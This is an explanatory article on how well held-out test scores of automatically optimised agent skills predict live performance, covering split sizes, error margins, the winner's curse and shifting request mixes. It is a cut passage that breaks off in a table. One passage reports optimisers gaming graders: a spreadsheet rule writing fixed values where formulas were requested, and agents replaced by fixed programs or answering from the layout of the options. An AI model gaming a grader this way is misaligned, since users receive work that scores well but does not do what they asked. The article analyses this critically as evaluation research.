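# What held-out test scores show about optimised agent skills in live use

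## What is an optimised agent skill, and what does its held-out score measure?

An agent skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. The agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and context. Skills hold knowledge that a general model lacks or applies unevenly, such as the steps for filling in a PDF form, the conventions of one company's database, or the exact format an answer must take. Experts write many skills by hand, and models draft others in one go. In 2026 several research groups published optimisers. These are programs, usually built on a second AI model, that propose changes to a skill, test the changed versions on tasks with known answers and keep the version that scores best.

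The main evidence that a finished skill works is its held-out score. This is its average score on a test set, a group of tasks that the optimiser did not use to write or choose the skill. A team that wants to release the skill also needs to know how well it will handle new requests from real users. How much the score helps with that depends on what goes into it.

### What a skill contains and when an agent reads it

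Agent Skills' *Specification* defines an open format in which each skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Free-form instructions follow, typically steps, examples and common edge cases. The folder may also hold scripts that the agent can run, reference documents and templates. *AGL-Skill* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows a real skill for PDF files, which has a SKILL.md, a separate guide to forms, a reference file and several scripts, including one that fills in form fields.

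Agents load these files in three stages. At startup the agent receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts these names and descriptions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole SKILL.md, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the extra files only if the task needs them.

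Loading can go wrong at each stage. In *Skill Issues*, Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026) optimised six skills for agents that work on the data platform Bauplan. Some of their checks failed because the agent had not invoked the expected skill, and the optimiser responded by editing the skill descriptions. For the last stage, *SkillGrad* (2026), a paper on another optimiser, gives counts from spreadsheet tasks. The agent read extra files in 113 of 120 runs (94%) with a third-party skill that had four of them, and in 259 of 360 runs (72%) with the paper's own optimised skills. Some of the remaining runs may not have needed the files, so they were not necessarily failures. Still, a rule in an extra file has no effect on a request if the agent does not read that file.

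### How SkillOpt rewrites a skill

Microsoft and three Chinese universities released the optimiser SkillOpt in May 2026, and later papers often use it as a baseline. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) changes only the skill's text. The weights of the target model, which carries out the tasks, stay fixed, as do the harness and the grader (the rule, program or AI model that scores each result).

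SkillOpt divides the available tasks into three sets. The optimiser studies results on the training set in order to propose edits. It uses the selection set to choose between candidates, as the proposed versions of the skill are called. The test set stays aside until the end. Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide* breaks each optimisation step into six stages, which run as follows with the default settings:

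1. The target model attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill, while the harness records its messages, tool calls, outputs and scores.
2. The optimiser reads these records in groups of eight, failures separately from successes. Failures give rise to new or corrected rules, and successes to rules that protect what already works.
3. It merges overlapping proposals and gives priority to corrections of failures.
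4. It ranks the proposals and keeps only the top few. The limit starts at four edits and falls to two as the run goes on.
5. It applies these edits to the skill, which produces a candidate.
6. The target model attempts the selection set with the candidate. If the candidate scores strictly higher than the current skill, it replaces it. A tie counts as a rejection.

Stage 2 groups tasks because a single failed task tends to suggest a fix for that task alone, whereas eight together reveal recurring errors. The limit in stage 4 guards against rewrites that delete useful rules. When Yang and colleagues removed it, the score fell from 77.5 to 75.7 on a spreadsheet benchmark and from 61.3 to 57.3 on a mathematics benchmark. Rejected edits go into a list, which the optimiser consults for the rest of that epoch (one pass through the training set) to avoid repeating them.

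A default run lasts four epochs. From the second onwards, the target model also repeats 20 training tasks with both the previous epoch's skill and the current one, and the optimiser writes a block of longer-term guidance into a protected part of the file. In the paper, this block has to pass the selection test like any other edit. According to the code repository for Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, the software now inserts the block without that test by default. A skill produced with the default settings can therefore contain untested instructions, and the paper's results do not cover that configuration.

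After the last epoch, the candidate with the best selection score goes through the test set. Write $r(x,s)$ for the score, between 0 and 1, that the agent gets on task $x$ with skill $s$, and $C$ for the candidates that came out of training. The procedure is then

$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s\in C}\frac{1}{|D_{\text{sel}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{sel}}} r(x,s),\qquad H(\hat{s})=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{test}}} r(x,\hat{s}).$$

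The left-hand formula picks the skill, and $H$ on the right is the held-out score.

### Split sizes and main results

Yang and colleagues' appendix gives a default ratio of 2:1:7 for training, selection and test tasks, with separate figures for the household benchmark ALFWorld. Microsoft's repository lists the exact sizes for SearchQA. For three other benchmarks, the table below uses counts from *GraphSkillEvo* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used the same splitting procedure. The OfficeQA sizes come from Tsui and colleagues, except for the selection set, whose size is calculated from the ratio. The scores are Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 in direct chat, where the skill is inserted directly into the model's instructions.

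| Benchmark | Task | Training | Selection | Test | No skill (%) | Optimised skill (%) | Accepted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Questions answered from web snippets | 400 | 200 | 1,400 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 4 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Editing Excel workbooks | 80 | 40 | 280 | 41.8 | 80.7 | 4 |
| OfficeQA | Numerical questions on Treasury bulletins | 50 | about 25 | 172 | 33.1 | 72.1 | 1 |
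| DocVQA | Questions about document images | 107 | 53 | 374 | 78.8 | 91.2 | 3 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Multiple-choice questions on theorems | 35 | 18 | 124 | 37.6 | 66.9 | 1 |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text-based world | 39 | 140 | 134 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 2 |

The average over the six rises from 58.8 to 82.3. Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise with seven target models and three ways of running them, 52 combinations in all, and SkillOpt came first or tied for first in every one. The finished skills are short, with a median of about 920 tokens. According to Microsoft's *SkillOpt* blog post, few edits survive, and the whole 39-point gain on OfficeQA came from one. Such a large gain from one edit suggests that the model could already do much of the work and was missing a convention. The rule that Yang and colleagues quote from the OfficeQA skill also suggests this, since it requires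 the agent to identify the right table, date and unit and to output the rounded value without extra labels.

Other groups have had more mixed results. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports SkillOpt runs with two newer models on three benchmarks of longer agentic work. Compared with the starting skill, the test score rose in two of the six cases, fell in three, by up to 11.1 points, and stayed level in one, where SkillOpt returned the starting skill unchanged. A skill can pass stage 6 of the loop and still score lower on the test, because that stage only requires a rise on the selection set. Test scores also vary between runs of the same recipe. Sun and colleagues ran SkillOpt five times on SpreadsheetBench with the small model GPT-5.4-nano and got test scores between 42.9 and 54.6.

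In this literature, "held-out" can refer to either the selection set or the test set. Yang and colleagues use it for both, in "held-out validation score" and "held-out test splits" respectively. Schneider and colleagues and Tsui and colleagues use it only for the test set. The paper with the mixed results calls the selection set a "dev set", and Microsoft labels the selection set "valid_seen" and the test set "valid_unseen" in its software. From here on, a held-out score is always a score on the test set, and a selection score is a score on the selection set. The distinction matters because the optimiser picks the candidate that did best on the selection set, which tends to inflate that candidate's selection score.

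### What the score is an average of

The formula for $H$ shows only tasks and a skill as inputs, but $r$ also depends on the target model, the harness, the grader, and the state of the tools and data at the time of the test. If any of these changes, $H$ can change even if the skill's text stays the same.

The harness alone can change the score considerably. With no skill, GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% of the SpreadsheetBench test tasks in direct chat, 27.5% in Codex (OpenAI's harness for coding agents) and 22.1% in Claude Code (Anthropic's). On OfficeQA the order was reversed, with 33.1% in direct chat, 38.3% in Codex and 57.6% in Claude Code. *SkillGLoW* (2026) describes a similar problem with LiveMathematicianBench. SkillOpt's environment for that benchmark, which uses its own prompt and method of shuffling the answer choices, gave a score of 0.077 on 53 tasks, while an agent with no skill scored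 0.226 on the same tasks in SkillGLoW's environment. So the 80.7 in the table above applies specifically to GPT-5.5 in direct chat. When Yang and colleagues moved finished skills to other models and harnesses, scores were still higher than with no skill, but the margins varied widely.

Direct chat also leaves out skill selection, which matters in live use. The model is always given the skill, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent with thirty installed skills would pick this one.

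Two papers may report the same score for quite different agents because they grade tasks differently. On SpreadsheetBench, a task counts as solved only if the workbook matches the correct answer at every required location. Schneider and colleagues instead score each task by the fraction of checks passed, so an agent that passed four out of five checks on every task would score 0.8 without completing any task correctly.

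### From the score to live results

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that receives 50,000 requests a day. Its test set holds 200 requests, 160 about order status and 40 about disputed refunds. The agent solves 156 of the 200 (78%) with its old skill and 164 (82%) with a new skill produced by an optimiser. If both percentages carried over exactly to live traffic, the agent would solve 41,000 requests a day with the new skill instead of 39,000.

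They may fail to carry over for several reasons, and it helps to write the reasons as a sum. Let $V(P,E,G)$ be the average result of one skill over all requests of a given mix $P$, in an environment $E$ (model, harness, tools, company policies), according to a measure of success $G$. The subscript 0 marks test conditions and 1 marks live use. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(P_1,E_1,G_1)-H ={}& [V(P_0,E_0,G_0)-H] && \text{sampling and selection error}\\
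&+[V(P_1,E_0,G_0)-V(P_0,E_0,G_0)] && \text{different requests}\\
&+[V(P_1,E_1,G_0)-V(P_1,E_0,G_0)] && \text{different environment}\\
&+[V(P_1,E_1,G_1)-V(P_1,E_1,G_0)] && \text{different measure of success}
\end{aligned}
$$

The terms in between cancel, so the four parts always add up to the whole gap. Each can be positive or negative.

Even if nothing else changed, the 82% would be subject to sampling and selection error. Another 200 requests from the same source would probably give a different score, and so would the same 200 on another day, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the shop had tried ten skills on the test set and kept the best, the 82% would also be partly due to luck.

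The part due to different requests arises because the score is an average weighted by the test set's mix of requests. Order-status requests make up 80% of the shop's test set and therefore 80% of the score, whatever customers actually send. Requests to change a delivery address do not affect the score, since the test set has none. Test sets often depart from live traffic on purpose. Schneider and colleagues had production logs in which imports made up 40% of computing operations, queries 35% and pipeline runs 25%, but they chose not to copy such proportions into their 780 tasks. The logs came partly from agents that were already using the existing skills, so well-documented functions were probably over-represented. Some rare operations also mattered for safety and needed coverage. Both reasons are sensible, but the resulting score does not estimate the average result over a day of Bauplan's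 traffic.

The environment can change after the test. For example, the target model may have a new version, the order system may have a renamed field, or the refund policy may have a shorter deadline. Some instructions in the skill may then be wrong, even though they were right when it was tested.

The last part arises because the shop wants an online outcome, such as solving a customer's problem without a second contact, while its grader compares the agent's reply with a stored answer. Optimisation can widen this difference because the optimiser keeps changes that raise the grader's score. One rule that SkillOpt learned for spreadsheets tells the agent to write computed values into the cells even when the request mentions formulas, because the grader reads cell values. A user who wanted a workbook that updates itself would receive fixed numbers. Tsui and colleagues saw a more extreme version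 when optimisers could edit the whole agent as well as its skill. On ALFWorld, almost every run without extra guidance replaced the model with a fixed program, and the average score reached 0.998. On LiveMathematicianBench, most runs answered part of the test from the structure of the answer options alone. Tsui and colleagues say that such solutions raise the score without making the agent better in any general sense.

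How much of a drop is attributed to changed requests and how much to a changed environment depends on which change is counted first. Suppose that refund disputes grow from 20% to 50% of the shop's requests, and that in the same week a change to the refund tool lowers the agent's score by 30 percentage points on disputes and has no effect on order status. If the tool change is counted first, at the old mix of requests, it accounts for 0.2 × 30 = 6 points of the drop. If it is counted second, at the new mix, as in the sum above, it accounts for 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. The total drop is the same either way, because the first method attributes the other 9 points to the changed mix. Anyone who reports how much of a drop came from the environment therefore has to state which order they used.

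For the shop's decision, the difference between the two skills' scores matters more than either score alone. If a fault in the order system lowers both scores by five points, the new skill still leads by four. But a new refund form that breaks only a rule the optimiser added could eliminate that lead without affecting the old skill.

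## How accurate is the score for the data it was measured on?

Sampling and selection error is the one part of the gap that a team can largely calculate from the test itself. Suppose for now that live requests come from the same source as the test tasks, that the model and tools stay the same, and that the grader measures what users want. (A systematic grader error would shift the score without widening any margin of error.) The support shop then needs to know how far the new skill's 82% could be from its true average, and whether the new skill is really better than the old one, which scored 78%.

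### What a clean test set guarantees

A test set is clean if its tasks are independent draws from the same source as future requests, and if nobody used results on them to write or choose the skill. The held-out score $H$ on a clean test set is an unbiased estimate of the skill's true average $V$. The score may be too high on one set and too low on another, but the errors would average to zero over many clean sets.

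Hoeffding's inequality limits the error on a single test set. For $n$ tasks with scores between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|H-V|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives a margin of $t=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 200 requests and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the margin is 9.6 percentage points. This margin is cautious because the inequality holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. For tasks that are either solved or failed, the usual normal approximation gives the shop a narrower margin of 5.3 points around its 82%.

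The margin has to be wider for the best of $K$ candidates, because any of the $K$ scores could be the misleading one. The chance that at least one of them is off by $t$ is at most $K$ times the chance for a single skill, so the margin becomes

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The table gives 95% margins for some of the set sizes in SkillOpt's benchmarks. The last column assumes a single skill that solves about 80% of tasks.

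| Tasks | Example | Hoeffding, one skill | Hoeffding, best of 10 | Normal approximation, one skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | LiveMathematicianBench selection set | ±32.0 points | ±40.8 | ±18.5 |
| 40 | SpreadsheetBench selection set | ±21.5 | ±27.4 | ±12.4 |
| 200 | SearchQA selection set | ±9.6 | ±12.2 | ±5.5 |
| 280 | SpreadsheetBench test set | ±8.1 | ±10.3 | ±4.7 |
| 1,400 | SearchQA test set | ±3.6 | ±4.6 | ±2.1 |

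*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026), a simplified version of SkillOpt, uses a related argument to explain why an optimiser needs a separate selection set. Its bound for tasks that the optimiser has studied includes a term for how much the finished skill depends on any single training task. This term is large if the skill hard-codes the fix for one failed task. The term drops out if the selection set is disjoint from and independent of the training set and the score has a bounded range. With $m$ selection tasks, the remaining error is of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/m}$. As printed, this bound has no term for the number of candidates, so it applies to one skill fixed in advance. For the best of $K$ candidates, $\ln(1/\delta)$ must be replaced with $\ln(K/\delta)$.

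Even the formula with $K$ assumes that all the candidates existed before anyone saw a selection score. SkillOpt writes each candidate after the earlier ones have passed or failed. If "pass" or "fail" is the only feedback at each step, a run of $K$ steps could produce up to $2^K-1$ different candidates, and the bound has to cover all of them. For ten steps and 200 tasks, the margin grows from 12.2 to 16.3 points.

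Shen and colleagues changed their split from 2:1:7 to 2:2:6 because two of their benchmarks had only 10 to 20 selection tasks and gave unstable scores. Doubling a selection set narrows the margin of error by about 29%. They also had a coding assistant edit skills after a single batch of tasks, with no selection test. The edited skills beat the full SkillOpt procedure on two benchmarks, but the spreadsheet skill fell below its starting score, a failure that even a noisy selection test can catch.

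Keeping a test set clean takes some care. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separated their tasks by identifier and later found twelve questions whose exact text also appeared among the tasks available for optimisation. At most two of the 600 held-out questions were affected in any one run, and the main results held without them. A different problem arises when several test questions come from the same document. An agent tends to get such questions right or wrong together, so the true margin of error is wider than it would be for the same number of unrelated questions.

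### Comparing two skills on the same requests

The shop ran both skills on the same 200 requests, so it can count the requests on which the result changed.

| | New skill solves | New skill fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old skill solves | 144 | 12 |
| Old skill fails | 20 | 24 |

The new skill fixes 20 requests and breaks 12. The other 168 have no bearing on which skill is better. With $b$ fixes and $c$ breaks, the gain and its standard error are

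$$\hat d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. If the shop had tested each skill on a different set of 200 requests, the interval would have run from about −3.8 to 11.8. An exact test (McNemar's) also shows no clear difference between the skills. If they were equally good, each of the 32 changed requests would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, would occur about 22% of the time.

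The new skill is still probably better, but 200 requests are too few to rule out that it is slightly worse. If fixes and breaks kept the same proportions, the shop would need roughly 780 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain at the usual 5% significance level.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports such counts for an optimiser that rewrites prompts, tested on nine combinations of benchmark and model. In five of them, the number of test items whose result changed was at least five times the net change. On a legal benchmark with 49 test items, one optimised prompt fixed eight items and broke nine, so 17 results changed for a net loss of one item. On a benchmark for following instructions, another prompt fixed twelve items and broke two. Accuracy rose in seven of the nine combinations. Applying the exact test to the paper's counts gives a p-value below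 0.05 in two of the nine.

Some of these changes would have occurred even if the prompt or skill had stayed the same, because agents do not solve the same tasks every time. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* measured this by running the unedited starting skill, or seed skill, three times on each test set. On average, 1.9% to 7.8% of all tasks went from failed in one run to solved in another, depending on the benchmark and model. At those rates, rerunning the old skill on 200 requests would produce 4 to 16 apparent fixes and as many apparent breaks. All 12 of the shop's breaks could be this kind of noise.

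A deterministic setting does not always remove this noise. Hu and Tang had their models pick the most likely next token every time, yet up to 9.8% of answers to school mathematics problems switched between correct and incorrect between runs. Servers process requests in batches, and small numerical differences between batches can alter a long answer.

Repeated runs reduce run-to-run noise, but they can't make up for having few tasks. Let $p_x$ be the chance that the agent solves task $x$, and suppose it attempts each of $n$ tasks $k$ times. If the attempts are independent, then

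$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]}{k}\right).$$

The first term reflects which tasks happened to be in the test set, and only the second shrinks with more attempts. On AutomationBench, a benchmark of business workflows with 120 test tasks, most tasks are solved almost always or almost never. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* fitted a distribution of task difficulty there, which implies a standard error of about 4.6 points for a single run and 4.2 for the average of three. Repeats help more when two skills are compared on the same tasks, because much of the effect of task difficulty cancels out. If both skills have the same chance of success on each task, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.2 points with one run each to 1.9 with three. These figures may be too low, because the seed's three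 runs with one model spanned 8.4 points, about twice what independent attempts would typically produce.

### Why the best of several candidates looks better than it is

Suppose an optimiser writes 20 candidates that would each solve exactly 70% of requests in the long run, and scores each on 100 tasks, with independent errors. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 78.6%, an overestimate statisticians call the winner's curse. A fresh test of the same candidate would give 70% on average.

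In practice, all the candidates attempt the same tasks. An easy set raises every score without changing which candidate comes first, so the effect is smaller. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best candidate will score about 76.1%.

Candidates usually differ in quality too, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang worked out how large that part is for loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions, usually four versions at a time, and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and $e$ that of the measurement error specific to each candidate. If both are normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is on average

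$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

If four candidates' true scores and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's measured score is on average 7.3 points above the candidates' mean, and half of that lead is luck. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 selection tasks, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead remained on held-out tasks.

The same problem can arise with a single candidate, because the optimiser keeps it only if its score goes up. If a candidate is truly one standard error worse than the current skill but passes anyway, its measured gain overstates its true effect by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Bad candidates are common enough for this to matter. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of Hu and Tang's rewrites were real improvements.

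Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used optimiser that rewrites a prompt after analysing failures and returns the version with the best selection score. The task model, the small Qwen3.5-4B, classified questions into 50 types for TREC and bank customers' messages into 77 types for Banking77. The table shows average gains over the starting prompt in five runs, each limited to 1,000 scored answers.

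| Task | Selection tasks | Gain on selection set (points) | Gain on 600 held-out tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 24.4 | 19.3 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

The size of the selection set strongly affected the apparent gain but hardly affected the real gain. More search made the overstatement worse. After 2,250 scored answers on TREC with 16 selection tasks, GEPA had collected 91 candidates, and its apparent gain had risen to 45.0 points, while the real gain was 18.5. Starting from a good prompt did not prevent the overstatement. When GEPA started from its own best earlier prompts, again with 16 selection tasks, the apparent gain was 25.0 points on both benchmarks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

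These tasks are short classifications. For longer agentic work, *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* compared ten skills from SkillOpt and GEPA with their seed, task by task. On the selection sets, which had 30 tasks or fewer, the new skills solved 12.5% of tasks that the seed had failed and failed 2.7% that it had solved. On the test sets, the figures were 8.9% and 6.9%. Most test-set differences were about as large as those between two runs of the seed.

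The exception was AutomationBench with the model GPT-6-Luna, where the two optimised skills newly solved about 15% of test tasks and newly failed 7.5% and 4.2%. Their selection scores had risen by only one and two tasks, so a small selection set can understate a real gain as well as show a false one.

The same paper simulated what the optimisers would have reported if every candidate had been identical to the seed. It estimated the seed's chance of solving each selection task, then replayed each optimiser's selection rule with random outcomes. In a single comparison, a copy of the current skill scored higher than the original 24% to 41% of the time. For the SkillOpt and GEPA runs with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the simulated gains matched or exceeded the reported gains with probability 0.56 to 0.94.

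Those probabilities depend partly on the starting score being low by chance. The seed had been scored on the selection set two or three times, and each of these runs measured its gain from the lowest of those scores. If the starting score is drawn at random instead, the probability for τ³-bench, one of the three benchmarks, falls to between 0.02 and 0.17. Selection from a low starting score is enough to explain the reported gains, but selection alone explains the gain on τ³-bench less well.

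A low starting score also inflated the selection-set gain in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026), which used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The study had 24 selection tasks and 500 test tasks, with no topic in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best prompt scored 0.202 higher than the starting prompt on the selection set and 0.079 higher on the test set, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. So the gain was real, but about two-fifths as large as the selection set had suggested. Of the 0.123 difference between the two gains, 0.093 arose because the best prompt scored higher on the selection set than on the test set, and 0.030 because the starting prompt scored lower on the selection set than on the test set.

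Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between the selection and test gains to selection on a small sample with a noisy AI judge. The size of the gap fits this explanation. The variation in their test results implies a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain on 24 tasks, so a gap of 0.123 is just under two standard errors, before any allowance for choosing among seven candidates. Two further runs with other random seeds had test gains of 0.130 and 0.112, and the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 over the three runs. Answers copied from training questions made up nearly half of the winning prompt, but they are unlikely to explain the gap because the training and selection sets had no topics in common. Even on the exact training questions it had copied from, the prompt gained only 0.090.

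### How a test set turns into a selection set

A test set gives an unbiased score only as long as its results do not influence which skill a team ends up with. Suppose the shop is disappointed by its new skill's score, changes the optimiser's settings, and tests the next skill on the same 200 requests. After ten rounds, it releases the skill with the highest score. If all ten skills truly solved 80% of requests and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 84.4%, which is more than the 82% that looked like progress. Using the test set to choose a skill inflates the score even if no skill was trained on it.

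Software can make it easy to select a skill on the test set by accident. SkillOpt's published code, for instance, scores three skills on the test set during a run, though the optimiser doesn't use these scores. If a developer releases whichever of the three scored highest, the test set has been used for selection. If all three skills had a true score of 80% and their errors were independent, the highest score on 280 test tasks would be about 2 points too high on average.

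The error can be much larger if the test tasks are used to develop the next version. As an experiment, Mitra and Mahmud let their optimiser see test examples, and accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without them. A developer who reads failed test tasks and adds a rule for each one is doing much the same by hand.

Public benchmarks can become less reliable in this way even if every team is careful. Several groups compare their optimisers with SkillOpt on the same six benchmarks, often with the same split. If a group builds on design choices that did well on those test tasks, its new method is no longer independent of the tasks. None of the margins given above allow for this effect, which is hard to measure because failed attempts often go unpublished.

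### What it costs to reduce the error

The most direct way to make selection scores less overstated is to use a larger selection set. In a study that Hu and Tang planned in advance, loops with 16 selection tasks ended with selection scores 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger sets also led to better prompts on TREC, where the average real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for one model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for another. Prompts for school mathematics did not clearly improve.

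Scoring a candidate on 256 tasks takes sixteen times as many scored answers as scoring it on 16. With a fixed number of scored answers, the optimiser therefore tries fewer candidates, which may be why GEPA's real gains did not grow. At 1,000 scored answers, the runs with 256 selection tasks had found only three candidates. Hu and Tang tried using fresh selection tasks in every round in one setting, and the real gain was smaller than with reused tasks, 14.4 points compared with 21.3, though the comparison had only three runs on each side. They suggest that when an optimiser reuses its tasks, a lucky score for the current skill is hard to beat, and this may keep out later candidates that are worse.

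Whether repeated runs help depends on the acceptance rule. In simulations for *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, a rule requiring two wins in a row accepted 6% to 17% of unchanged candidates, compared with 24% to 41% for a rule requiring one win. The two-win rule kept 55% to 94% of edits that truly solved two more selection tasks, so it lost some improvements, and it needs a second run for every candidate that wins the first. Accepting any candidate with a higher total over three runs did worse than using a single run. It accepted 34% to 45% of unchanged candidates, because ties count as rejections and are rarer over three runs.

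Repeating only the grading may help less. Lumer and colleagues had the AI judge score each result three times during optimisation. The test gains of the two runs were closer together than with single scoring, but no larger on average.

Another approach is to accept a candidate only if its fixes outnumber its breaks by a set margin. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (Shang and Yang, 2026) runs the agent with and without each proposed skill on the same tasks. A candidate must first pass on small sets of tasks. It is then tested on 32 new tasks of the kind it is meant to help with and on 12 guardrail tasks outside that scope, where it may cause at most one extra failure. On the 32 tasks, the success rate must rise by at least 5 percentage points, which requires only two more fixes than breaks. The method also calculates the p-value of an exact paired test but does not require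 it to be low. If six results changed purely by chance, fixes would lead by two or more 34% of the time, so the final stage alone is a fairly weak filter. The earlier stages and an AI review of the agent's behaviour add some protection.

Stricter rules also reject useful changes. When Hu and Tang required a p-value below 0.05 on 16 selection tasks, a candidate that broke no tasks had to fix at least five to pass. This rule rejected so many useful changes that the real gains on TREC were 7.4 and 12.3 points lower than with the simple rule of keeping any candidate that scores higher. They also tried choosing a candidate on half of the selection set and confirming it on the other half, and separately tried a threshold calibrated on earlier runs. Neither did better than the simple rule over complete runs.

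A team can instead leave the optimiser unchanged and correct the gain it reports. Hu and Tang used the optimiser's own records to estimate how much of each winner's lead was real and reduced the reported gain accordingly, which needs no further test runs. With 16 selection tasks, the correction cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but a single estimate was still typically off by 10.7 points. The correction removed too much on one benchmark and too little on the others.

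*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for selection. After the optimiser finishes its search and leaves a fixed shortlist of candidates, the method randomly splits a separate pool of tasks many times. In each split, one part of the pool sets each candidate's weight, and the other part supplies the scores for a weighted average. The final estimate is the average over all splits. To get the interval, the method randomly reweights the tasks many times and measures how much the estimate would vary, including each task's effect on the candidates' weights.

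The interval is valid when the pool of independent tasks is large and the shortlist no longer changes. The weights must also change smoothly with the scores, which rules out simply picking the top candidate unless the method is modified. With the settings of the main experiments, two candidates that score 82% and 78% would receive weights of about 51% and 49%. The result would be close to the average of the two scores, so a team that always releases the top candidate would need a different estimate.

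The simplest correction is a clean test set that the team uses once. Hu and Tang scored both the starting prompt and the final one on 64 tasks that had played no part in selection. This took 128 extra answers, a tenth of the budget for a loop with 16 selection tasks. Using the fresh scores removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the typical gain in these experiments. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks. Once the result has influenced the next version of the skill, those tasks can no longer test it cleanly. To detect gains of 4 points in a new version every month, the shop needs about 780 newly graded requests a month.

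## What happens to the score when the mix of live requests changes?

A margin of error around a held-out score applies only to requests from the source that supplied the test tasks. If the support shop's customers want other things next month, the score can be wrong by more than that margin, even if the model, the tools and the refund policy stay the same. A change in requests can also change which of two skills performs better, because an edit may help with one kind of request and harm another.

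### How live requests change

Users often ask for the same kinds of things in different proportions. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) compared conversations with its Claude chatbot in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Almost all the work tasks had appeared in earlier samples. Some changes depend on the day of the week or the time of year. In the June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test set drawn from weekdays in May would under-represent personal use and tax questions.

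Users can also send kinds of request that the test set lacks. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition competition in which Census workers wrote the training samples but high-school students wrote the official test. Systems with less than 1% error on the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. The shop would have a similar problem if it began to sell subscriptions and customers asked how to pause one.

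The right answer to the same words may also change, which statisticians call concept shift. Before the shop sold subscriptions, "Can I still cancel?" referred to an order that had not shipped. Now it may refer to a monthly plan, in which case cancelling the latest order would be a mistake. Stored answers also go out of date when a company rewrites its rules, though that is a change in the environment rather than in the requests. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at the food-delivery company Keeta, where procedures can change at any time. The team judges each failed conversation by the policy in force when it took place and builds the test for each candidate from the latest procedures.

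Much of the change in requests seems to come from new users rather than from existing users changing their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026) studied six months of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. But the habits of the roughly 12,000 individual users they followed hardly changed, and most of the trend came from newcomers who behaved differently from earlier users. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found a similar shift from search towards writing in about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace assistant. For the shop, a launch in a new country is therefore a stronger reason to retest than the passage of time.

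### When the better skill becomes the worse one

The shop's two skills scored 78% and 82% overall, but their results differ sharply between the two kinds of request.

| | Test requests | Old skill solves | New skill solves | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 160 | 128 (80%) | 144 (90%) | 18 | 2 |
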